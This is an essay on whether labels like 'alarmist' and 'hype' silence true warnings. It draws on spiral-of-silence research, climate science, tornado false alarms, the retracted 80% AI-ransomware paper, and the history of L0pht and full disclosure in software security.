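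One person's silence can also encourage another's. The German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence in 1974. As Nekmat (2019) summarises the theory, people fear ostracism, so they keep quiet on contentious issues when they think the dominant opinion is against them. Others then hear their view less often and think it is rarer than it is. In a meeting of ten engineers, for example, six might privately think a possible flaw deserves a test. If three of those six keep quiet, only three people speak for the test and four speak against it. One of the three may then feel outnumbered and drop the subject, which leaves two against four, even though six of the ten still think the flaw deserves a test.

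Later tests support the theory, but the average effect is small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combines 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and reports a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceive for their opinion and how willing they are to express it. In a group where half the people felt supported and half spoke up, that correlation would mean that 55% of the supported people spoke up, compared with 45% of the others. The link was no weaker online than offline. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experienced directly; in the same example, the shares would be 67% and 33%.

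These studies concern political opinions, so applying them to bug reports is speculative. If the pattern carries over, a teammate's joke about doomers will silence more engineers than a politician's speech will. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who talk openly about their views attract friends who share them. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps with this problem, but few researchers have done so. Matthes, in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, used three rounds of a survey about unemployment and found evidence that people's willingness to speak changes with the support they perceive for their views.

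### Climate scientists and the charge of alarmism

Critics have accused climate scientists of alarmism for decades. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that these scientists tend to underestimate future changes, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Their main evidence comes from comparing later measurements with forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice shrank much faster in the summer of 2007 than in any of the models in that year's IPCC report. And by 2009 no IPCC projection had allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as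 much carbon as the atmosphere.

Some forecasts were too high. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed, though its later temperature forecasts were about right. The comparisons also cover only a few quantities and share much of their data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. A low forecast also doesn't prove that anyone held back. Scientific American listed sparse sensors, conflicting definitions of the Arctic, and a subconscious bias among scientists as possible reasons that Arctic warming had exceeded the projections of a respected set of models.

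A case from ozone research involves dismissive labels more directly. In February 1992, NASA scientists who had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The insults may have caused this caution, but the embarrassment of a failed forecast might have done so on its own. In the winter of 2010–11, an Arctic ozone hole did form, comparable to those over Antarctica in some years.

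Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and on the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many climate scenarios the scientists' own best guesses had been worse than those the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that every report had given too little emphasis to the extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, which attributed global warming to human activity. Later authors, he said, became more cautious. These are two men's impressions of their colleagues, but they describe scientists publishing something milder than they believed.

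The ice sheet itself is a less clear example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. It left out any rapid change in the flow of the polar ice sheets, because its models handled this badly. Soon afterwards several scientists published higher estimates, some as high as two metres. Several scientists who wrote the report told the interviewers they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. A committee that has to reach agreement may well omit a number nobody can calculate reliably, whether or not its members fear being called alarmists.

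Brysse and colleagues treat labels as only a secondary influence, writing that the risk of being accused of alarmism "may well be a factor affecting some scientists". Because the attacks were fiercest in the United States and IPCC authors come from all over the world, Brysse and colleagues put more weight on science's own values, such as restraint and distrust of emotion, which push scientists in the same direction as the critics do. They point to the debate of the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet many geologists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too dramatic. They also ask whether sounding alarmed hurts women more, because people are quicker to dismiss them as emotional, but leave this to future research.

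In a recent reply, *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's six assessments and from ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers leaned towards the severe end of the ranges in its technical summaries, and the news outlets leaned further still, though both stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepted. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke, a longtime critic of the IPCC, puts the summaries' shift at 4 to 13% of the largest shift the scoring allowed and concludes that the study's result "comprehensively refutes" the claim that scientists play down their findings.

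That goes too far, because Brysse and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened, while Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with the documents they summarise. If a technical report gives a range of 20 to 60 centimetres for sea-level rise, a summary that stresses the 60 is more dramatic than the report but still too mild if the sea rises by 80. The 2007 assessment may have erred in both ways, since it left out rapid ice loss and its summary shifted the most towards severity.

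Galiani and colleagues' finding does count against the simple idea that fear of labels makes authors more cautious, though. Authors who feared being called "alarmist" should have been most careful in the summary for policymakers, because journalists and politicians mostly rely on it. The evidence isn't decisive, because member governments help write the summary and may be partly responsible for the shift.

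The cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky gives labels a larger role. In a paper with Oreskes and others, he coined the term "seepage" for the influence of public attacks on what scientists write. In Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, he said that scientists are already reticent and become more so when they expect to be attacked for alarmism. One mechanism he and his co-authors propose is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks the others reject it, like the silent engineers in the meeting. Climate scientists were divided about the paper. According to *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said the results "strike a chord with me", while Richard Betts of the UK Met Office wrote a long critique. Since Oreskes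 worked on both the seepage paper and *Climate change prediction*, the two are not independent assessments.

*A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) reports that some climate scientists see activism as a duty, while others fear it would damage their credibility and get them labelled "tree huggers". In one survey of IPCC scientists, 81% thought that scientists should engage in advocacy, but only 66% did so themselves. Fear of labels might explain part of that gap, but so might a lack of time. In another study, a scientist said that anyone who let the attacks get them down was "no longer a climate scientist". If so, interviews with working scientists miss the people the attacks affected most, because they have already left.

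### Keeping the belief and refusing the name

People may also keep making a claim while avoiding the name for it. The psychologists Michael Wood and Karen Douglas studied this in *What about building 7?* (2013), using comments about the attacks of 11 September 2001 posted under news articles from the second half of 2011. The sample contains 2,174 comments by 1,156 authors, taken from the websites of ABC News, CNN, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. Wood and Douglas included only comments meant to persuade, and they recorded how each one used "conspiracy theory" or a variation of it.

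| Use of the term | Comments suggesting a conspiracy (1,459) | Comments defending the usual account (715) |
|---|---|---|
| For the writer's own view | 31 | 1 |
| For the opposing view | 63 | 166 |
| For both views | 4 | 0 |
| Disputed the term | 65 | 1 |
| Did not use it | 1,296 | 547 |

Wood and Douglas (2015), in *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews*, interpret these figures as a sign that people avoid the label because of its stigma. The 1,296 comments that never used the term are weak evidence for this, because people seldom name the category their beliefs belong to. The 65 comments that objected to the term are better evidence, because only about half as many accepted it. Some commenters complained that people use the term to silence dissent, and others applied it to the official account, which they called "the official conspiracy theory". But they may have objected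 because they thought the label was inaccurate, not because of its stigma.

The label didn't silence these writers. They wrote two-thirds of the comments, although they held a minority opinion in the West and their opponents were more hostile (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for these writers). But online commenters can often use pseudonyms, unlike an engineer in a meeting. The sample also leaves out anyone the label did silence.

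The commenters may have hidden feelings of powerlessness. Earlier research had linked such feelings to conspiracy beliefs, but only two of the 2,174 comments expressed them. Wood and Douglas suggest that people hid these feelings because they are unattractive in someone trying to persuade others.

A security researcher could do something similar by reporting a flaw and leaving out any fears about where AI is heading. That would be better for the maintainer who has to fix the flaw, because the report would contain only claims the maintainer can test. But the wider debate would lose the opinion of someone with first-hand experience of what the models can do.

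### What is known about AI and security researchers

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They use "discourse impairment" to mean communication problems that stop people and institutions from jointly assessing and dealing with the risk that AI causes human extinction. One possible cause is alarmism. If too many concerns turn out to be unreasonable, people may come to see the whole subject as inflammatory, a version of the false alarm effect. Another is politics, since opinions about AI risk could become tied to ideology, as opinions about climate change have. On this point they cite Brysse and colleagues for the idea that scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. They also mention the subject's association with science fiction, and researchers' fear that sharing what they know could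 help someone do harm.

It is hard to reduce both alarmism and the fear of seeming alarmist. Researchers who speak only when they are certain will hold back some true warnings, but encouraging them to voice every worry will lead to more false alarms. The conflict is milder for concrete security warnings, because a quick test can expose a false one before many people act on it.

Critch and Krueger call for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable expressing their views honestly to one another and to the public. They offer no data on this, and they write about extinction rather than hacking. There is little evidence that AI and security researchers censor themselves to protect their reputations. The case for it rests largely on a plausible mechanism and on parallels with political conversation and climate science. The interviews behind *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* are more relevant,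 but the interviewees had kept speaking.

A useful anonymous survey would ask researchers whether they had softened, delayed or dropped a particular warning in the past year, and why. It would need to separate fear for their reputations from other reasons for silence, such as an employer's rules, doubts about the evidence, the danger of helping attackers or a coordinated disclosure still under way. It should also include people who have left the field, for the reason the climate interviews suggest.

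### When a label makes people speak up

Labels can also have the opposite effect. Brysse and colleagues note that many scientists enjoy resisting conventional wisdom, so outside pressure might lead some to oppose it. Some groups have also adopted an insult as their name. The *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle militant campaigners for women's votes, and the campaigners later made it the title of their newspaper. The "happy doomers" of the peak-oil board and Liron Shapira did much the same on a smaller scale.

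People who share a label can support one another, which makes it easier to keep talking. In spiral of silence terms, they see support around them even when the wider public disagrees. The climate scientists in Calabria and Marks's review used graveyard humour to cope with attacks, and such jokes work best among people in the same position. Labelling a warning can also bring it to new listeners, because a critic who mocks a claim in public usually has to repeat it.

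These benefits go mainly to people who already belong to a group. An engineer who has a single bug to report and no interest in the movement gets no sense of belonging from being called a "doomer" and risks guilt by association. Labels may therefore change who gives warnings as well as how many people do. If people who are 60% sure stop speaking up while those who are certain embrace the label, the public will hear mostly from people who are certain. Listeners could then reasonably conclude that the people who warn about AI are extremists, although the label had discouraged the moderates from speaking. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the survey of researchers could do so by comparing the confidence of those who spoke with the confidence of those who kept quiet.

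## When is it reasonable to discount an alarm?

Labels may silence people whose warnings are true, but a listener who took every alarm seriously would have time for little else. Maintainers of popular software already have to deal with worthless AI-generated bug reports. Someone who dismisses a warning as "hype" may simply be trying to keep enough time for their work.

### Why there are too many alarms

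Even an alarm from an agency with nothing to sell takes up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. Those warnings covered whole counties, so they included many people nowhere near the storm. A warning for the storm's likely path wastes less time, just as a bug report that names the affected version spares people running other versions.

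People who warn about computer security also have reasons to exaggerate. A forum essay, *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, describes these incentives. Nobody notices when a large company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack. Researchers get no credit for correctly saying that a type of attack won't matter, because this seems obvious afterwards, and if they wrongly say that it will, people forget the mistake within about three years. The safest way to build a reputation is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and take credit for whatever does. Predictions of disaster also raise researchers' pay, and the field attracts people who already believe that security is a big problem.

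Inexperience also leads to false alarms. According to the essay, beginners can easily describe an attack that sounds convincing to an ordinary software engineer. When they try it, it "almost" works but fails because the engineers who built the system expected something similar and blocked one small step. The essay compares these beginners to chess players who "see ghosts", defending against threats that aren't there because they can't read a complicated position.

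The essay relies on industry experience and doesn't count false alarms. Its claim that people forget them also conflicts with a common argument for using labels like fearmongering, that each false alarm makes the public less likely to heed the next warning. False alarms couldn't have this effect if everyone forgot them. Most of the evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from weather forecasting.

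### Do people stop responding after false alarms?

Forecasters who worry about public complacency still draw on the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 laboratory work on crying wolf. The US National Weather Service measures its own record with the false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that turn out to be false. A tornado warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives a ratio of 74% for tornado warnings over the preceding five years.

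In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the false alarm effect by comparing deaths and injuries from American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

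However, casualty records can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the calculation didn't account for. Trainor and colleagues instead asked people what they had done during a recent warning, within a month of the event. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county predicted whether that person took protective action, but not how common the person thought false alarms were. This is puzzling, because one would expect false alarms to change behaviour by changing people's opinion of the warnings. The Weather Service doesn't announce afterwards that a warning was false, and people disagree about what a false alarm is. They may learn from their neighbours to ignore warnings, without thinking about the ratio.

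Other studies have found no effect. Trainor and colleagues list several on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more care.

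The wording of a warning may also matter. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. People were more willing to trust and follow a warning when it included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Deciding whether to salt imaginary roads has much lower stakes than responding to a tornado warning, so the benefit may be different in a real emergency.

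The evidence that false alarms make people less likely to listen to later warnings is mixed. Even if they do, forecasters shouldn't avoid false alarms regardless of the consequences. They can reduce the number without getting any better at forecasting if they wait for stronger evidence before they warn. American forecasters have done this, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and as a result they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice affected casualties about equally, which suggests that the Weather Service can't save lives just by accepting more of one to reduce the other. Critics who punish every false alarm push security researchers into the same tradeoff. Mackie's *'Deaf Ears'* (2016) describes how emergency agencies already feel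 this pressure and may play down a danger or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of warnings.

Security differs from weather in two ways that make it harder to judge a warner's record. Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, but installing a fix can stop an attack, so a security warning that people heed may look like a false alarm afterwards. The Year 2000 bug has this reputation partly because programmers spent years correcting dates in old software. The second difference is that a single agency issues the tornado warnings, whereas thousands of unconnected people issue security warnings. A company's exaggerated press release is a reason to doubt its next one, but a much weaker reason to doubt a stranger's bug report, unless the stranger used the same methods.

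### How much a label tells a busy listener

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 alarms are serious, and that critics label 80% of the false alarms "hype" but only 40% of the serious ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe critics with fairly good judgement.

| | Serious | False | Total | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 20 | 760 | 780 | 2.6% |
| Not labelled | 30 | 190 | 220 | 13.6% |
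| All alarms | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

An alarm without the label is about five times as likely to be serious as one with it. A maintainer with time for only 220 tests should start with the unlabelled alarms, because testing them will find 30 serious flaws, compared with about 11 in a random selection. But the labelled group contains 20 of the 50 serious flaws.

More generally, let *s* be the share of alarms that are serious, *t* the share of serious alarms that critics label and *f* the share of false alarms that they label. The chance that a labelled alarm is serious is then

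*st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

If critics label serious and false alarms equally often, *t* equals *f* and the expression reduces to *s*. The chance that an alarm is serious stays at 5% with or without the label, so the listener learns nothing from it. This is true even of critics who are usually right. Someone who calls every alarm hype is right about 95% of them, but their calling another one hype doesn't change the chance that it is serious.

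A label from several critics is stronger evidence than a label from one only if they judged independently. In the example, one label halves the odds that an alarm is serious, from 1:19 to 1:38 (one serious alarm for every 38 false ones). Five independent labels would halve the odds five times, to 1:608. If four of the critics just repeated the first, the odds are still 1:38. Most people in a public argument have read what others wrote before they join in, so the true odds are probably much closer to 1:38.

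Whether to run a test also depends on what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is serious, *L* the loss if the listener ignores a serious one, and *C* the cost of the test. If the test is reliable and a fix would prevent the loss, the test is worth running when

*pL* > *C*.

A four-hour test costs $400 if the engineer's time costs $100 an hour. When an alarm has been labelled, the test is worth running if the possible loss is more than $15,600. An attack that would cost the company $1 million represents an expected loss of about $25,600, or 64 times the cost of the test, so skipping the test would be foolish even though the label is informative.

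The label changes the decision in some cases. If the test takes two weeks and costs $8,000, it is worth running on an unlabelled alarm when the possible loss is more than about $59,000, and on a labelled one when the loss is more than $312,000. Between those figures, a listener can reasonably test the unlabelled alarm and skip the labelled one. These figures hold only if an attacker would certainly use any flaw left in place. If the chance is only one in ten, the possible loss has to be ten times as large to justify the test.

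The example also assumes the critics' accuracy is known, but nobody seems to have measured it for security warnings. If maintainers never test the alarms that critics label, they can't find out how many were serious. Testing a small random sample would reveal this over time. With the numbers above, one in 39 would be serious.

### When the warner's motive matters

Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues describe an exchange in which challenging the speaker is a proper reply. A divorce lawyer predicts that a man on trial will get at least 12 years and adds, "As a lawyer I know these things." A friend answers that a divorce lawyer is not a criminal lawyer and asks why anyone should believe the prediction. The lawyer had supported the claim only with professional standing, so questioning that standing addressed the argument directly.

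The same reasoning applies to motives. If a security company announces that its private data show a wave of AI attacks, its interest in selling protection matters because readers have only the company's word for the claim. That interest doesn't matter if the company instead publishes a file that crashes a particular program, because anyone with a copy of the program can open the file and check.

Even where motive is relevant, it can only justify giving a warning less weight. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a program has a certain flaw. A researcher with nothing to gain would report the flaw 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. That researcher's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. A salesperson who would issue the warning 90% of the time if the flaw existed, but also 60% of the time if it didn't, should raise the estimate only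 to about 14%. If the salesperson would say the same thing either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. It shouldn't fall below that, because an unreliable warning isn't evidence that the program is safe. Hearing that "they're just selling something" is therefore not a reason to conclude that there is no flaw.

Motive can also matter when the test is public, if whoever gives the warning implies more than the test shows. A company might use its AI model to attack 500 programs, break into one and publish a genuine demonstration of that attack. A reader should ask what happened with the other 499 before believing that such attacks commonly succeed.

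The people who can test a warning may also change over time. During coordinated disclosure, the program's maker has the proof of concept and the public doesn't. A journalist can therefore be fair in raising the motive of whoever reported the flaw, while for the maker that motive is irrelevant because it can run the test itself. The maker also has a motive to dismiss the flaw as theoretical, because then it doesn't have to pay to fix it.

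### The 80% ransomware figure

In 2025, critics mocked a widely repeated claim about AI and ransomware, and they turned out to be right. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That April, two researchers affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It linked 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI.

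The figure of 2,272 came from classing eight ransomware groups as AI users and adding up all their attacks, whether or not AI had played any part in a particular one. LockBit alone accounted for 815. By this method, a single use of AI would be enough for all of a group's attacks to be counted.

The total of 2,811 is also suspicious. Another table in the paper lists each year's attacks by ten groups, and its 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811, so the total seems to leave out every other ransomware group. If so, the 80% is only the share of these ten groups' attacks carried out by eight large ones, with Play and Medusa accounting for the rest. The table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would have made the figure 100%.

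The evidence that the groups used AI was thin in places. For Akira, which made 314 of the attacks, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the attacks they were counting. Their support for FunkSec was more relevant, because the security company Check Point had written about its alleged use of AI, but FunkSec accounted for under 3% of the total. Siegel and colleagues also described WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, as AI-powered. Both programs copied themselves automatically between machines, which doesn't require AI.

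News sites repeated the figure for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) assured readers in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense" (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*). Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said the paper wrongly described them as AI users and gave no evidence. He also objected that it described Emotet, malware he said had been gone for years, as driven by AI. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he pointed out that companies that investigate break-ins mostly trace them to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the spread of WannaCry, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methodology.

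MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Michael Siegel's summary of the main points was far milder than the claim in the subtitle. He said that ransomware groups were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this and that companies could prepare.

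Beaumont and Hutchins were scornful, but Beaumont also gave reasons that others could check. He added that the paper looked more like marketing than science. This was relevant because two of its four authors worked for a security company, and readers had to trust the authors' judgement about which groups used AI. The faulty counting would have discredited the figure no matter who produced it.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this episode that criminals weren't using AI. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports that, in a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack said AI had made it more effective. Proofpoint's Ryan Kalember said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it, for example by making fraudulent emails more convincing.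 *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (CBS News, October 2026) gave a higher figure from another survey of victims.

These surveys don't support the 2025 figure. They rely on victims' impressions, and a victim often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email. They also count attacks in which AI only helped. Proofpoint has a commercial interest too, since it sells email security. But the surveys fit Siegel's milder claim better than the view that AI ransomware is a myth.

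Another alarm from 2025 was partly right. The security company ESET reported the first AI-powered ransomware, and its researcher thought criminals were already using it. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* explains that it was a prototype from New York University. A critic could fairly call the report of criminal use a false alarm, but it would have been wrong to dismiss the whole story as "hype", because the prototype was real and a complete attack needed only about 70 cents' worth of commercial AI services.

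### "POC or GTFO"

Some security researchers respond to doubtful claims by demanding a demonstration. Their slogan is "POC or GTFO", a ruder way of saying "show a proof of concept or get lost". Even a persuasive argument that a flaw exists earns its author no respect until someone makes the attack work, ideally on a product in use or at least on a small test program. The forum essay on this culture recommends this practice as a remedy for the incentives to exaggerate.

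The essay illustrates the benefits with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. A partygoer who knows a little about security tells the developer of fingerd, a network program, that the C programming language makes it easy to corrupt memory by accident. The partygoer guesses how an attacker might exploit this, and the two agree on a defence. The guess is wrong, so the defence fails and much of the internet later goes down.

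In a second version, the developer demands a proof of concept. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was mistaken and comes back with an attack that works on a sample program. The attacker enters a password that is too long for the space set aside for it. The excess overwrites the address where the program will continue, so the program runs commands the attacker has hidden in the password. The two can now defend against the real attack by stopping the machine from running anything stored in that part of memory. In the essay's story, a more inventive attacker gets around this defence and the internet still isn't saved, but the developer at least starts from an accurate picture of the problem.

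This is a good argument for demonstrations, because it shows that they help people fix a flaw as well as believe in it, but it is a weaker argument for ignoring everyone who doesn't have one. The partygoer was right from the start that programs like fingerd were vulnerable, and someone without eight weeks to spare would never have come back. The developer, who had the program's code and knew how it worked, could probably have tested the idea faster. Requiring the warner to do all the work makes sense when the listener has hundreds of reports to deal with, but less sense when the listener could run the test in an afternoon.

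The essay's main example of an overblown danger is Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to it. According to the essay, discoveries of this kind usually fail in practice because engineers at cloud companies have already blocked some small but necessary step. It gives no figures to support this. Google researchers published working Rowhammer exploits in 2015, and an attack that fails against a well-defended cloud service can still succeed against an ordinary laptop.

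Exaggeration is sometimes punished. Siegel and colleagues were publicly ridiculed, and their paper was taken off MIT Sloan's website. But critics could discredit the paper because it gave exact numbers and named the groups. Had it said only that AI was "transforming" ransomware, critics would have had little to check, and it probably would not have been withdrawn. If critics mostly punish errors they can prove, they give people who issue warnings a reason to stay vague. It would be fairer to treat a specific claim that turns out to be wrong more gently than a vague one that nobody can test.

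People who wrongly dismiss warnings often escape punishment as well, because attackers never use most flaws. The essay's point that the public remembers failed reassurances after a disaster is fair, but inside a company there may be no disaster and no record that anyone gave a warning.

Some dangers are also too serious to demonstrate. One reader of the essay replied that nobody should want a proof of concept (POC) for a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and with harmful goals. The reader suggested softening the slogan to "POC || admit you're unsure". Someone with an argument but no demonstration could then still give a warning, as long as they said how uncertain they were. The listener could give the warning a low probability instead of zero, and even a 2.6% chance of a million-dollar loss justifies four hours of an engineer's time.

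## How did software flaws stop being dismissed as theoretical?

In the 1990s, software makers could dismiss a reported flaw as theoretical because few customers were able to check. That became much harder once researchers started publishing attacks that anyone could run.

### How makers answered reports

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a software flaw told its maker privately and waited. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which checked the report, alerted the maker and published the details once a fix existed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this worked badly because CERT wouldn't publish without a fix, so makers faced no deadline and many flaws stayed unfixed for years. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or smeared them even when they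 left out the details.

Software makers also had little commercial reason to act. "People only invest money to solve real problems, as opposed to hypothetical ones," the computer scientist Dan Wallach said in The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015). Customers bore most of the loss when a system failed, so makers risked little by calling a flaw hypothetical.

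Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq in 1993 for people who wanted more than CERT's vague advisories. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* reports that the first archived post was about a recent CERT advisory, and that a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the post's author for "exactly the information I wanted to see". Bugtraq became a centre of the full disclosure movement.

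### L0pht and the word "theoretical"

L0pht was a group of hackers who shared a workspace in Boston from 1992. Their website quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", and below the quote was their motto, "L0pht, Making the theoretical practical since 1992."

Nobody has established which flaw Microsoft was talking about. For *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, Jericho asked L0pht's members and got several answers. Weld Pond (Chris Wysopal) remembered a Microsoft spokesperson making the remark and L0pht writing an exploit in reply. He thought the flaw might have been in how Windows handled remote logins, but wasn't certain. Space Rogue thought it concerned Windows NT passwords. Mudge (Peiter Zatko) recalled a magazine piece that called L0phtCrack, the group's password-guessing program, a theoretical risk, and said the group coined its motto soon afterwards.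 But Weld Pond dated the motto to about 1995, and L0phtCrack came out in 1997, so at least one of these memories is wrong. Mudge also remembered an earlier, similar argument, unrelated to Microsoft, with Eric Allman, the author of the mail program Sendmail. Someone else in the discussion found the quotation on an archived copy of L0pht's page, but Jericho gives no original statement from Microsoft.

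In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that copied the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw", because the tool only worked for someone who already had administrator access. L0phtCrack, released the next month, took the scrambled passwords and guessed the originals. It had the same limitation, but L0pht promised a version that wouldn't need the administrator's password. Microsoft's Mike Nash called that claim "unsubstantiated" (Lange, 1997, *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*). He was right at the time, because L0pht hadn't published the new version, though it said the program worked in its own tests.

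L0pht released version 1.5 in July. It could crack passwords from logins recorded as they crossed a network, so an attacker needed access to the network between the two machines but no account on either. In *L0phtcrack 1.5 Lanman / NT password hash cracker*, Mudge (1997) explained why the guessing was so fast. To work with older machines, Windows NT also sent passwords in an older scrambled form, which ignored the difference between capital and small letters and split a 14-character password into two halves that an attacker could guess separately. If the password contained only letters, each half had about 26⁷, or 8 billion, possibilities, compared with 26¹⁴, or about 65 billion billion, for the whole password. An ordinary fast computer of the time could try every possible half in 26 hours. Mudge mocked a Windows NT magazine for saying that breaking the passwords would take about 5,000 years.

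Any customer could now download the program and run it on their own network, which settled the argument about whether the attack worked but didn't make customers safe. Microsoft offered a fix that turned off the older form, but according to Mudge this cut off machines running Windows 95, which most companies still used.

### Why a published exploit left makers fewer choices

Schneier described how a software maker's reply depended on what the researcher published. The maker could deny that a flaw existed if the researcher described it only vaguely, and could call it theoretical if the researcher gave technical details without code. Once the researcher published working code, customers and journalists could run it, and a maker who still denied the flaw would look dishonest. Attackers could run it too, so each week without a fix put customers at greater risk. Fixing the flaw quickly was then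 usually the maker's cheapest option. The code also let outsiders check that the fix worked.

In a recent case Schneier cited, Niels Ferguson had found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but didn't publish the details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the break "theoretical" and said the system was still secure. Without those details, potential buyers couldn't test either claim and had to decide whether to trust Ferguson or Intel.

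Publication also gave makers a reason to negotiate. L0pht's Christien Rioux, known as Dildog, found a flaw in Internet Explorer 4 that let a web page run an attacker's commands on a visitor's computer. L0pht posted a harmless demonstration that only froze the computer, and Rioux published the exploit. In *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018), Weld Pond recalls that Microsoft then emailed to offer a deal in which L0pht would report such flaws in advance, Microsoft would fix them, and L0pht could publish afterwards. He calls this the first coordinated disclosure. Since 1988, CERT had been withholding details until makers had a fix, but now Microsoft itself asked for the delay because it expected L0pht to publish anyway.

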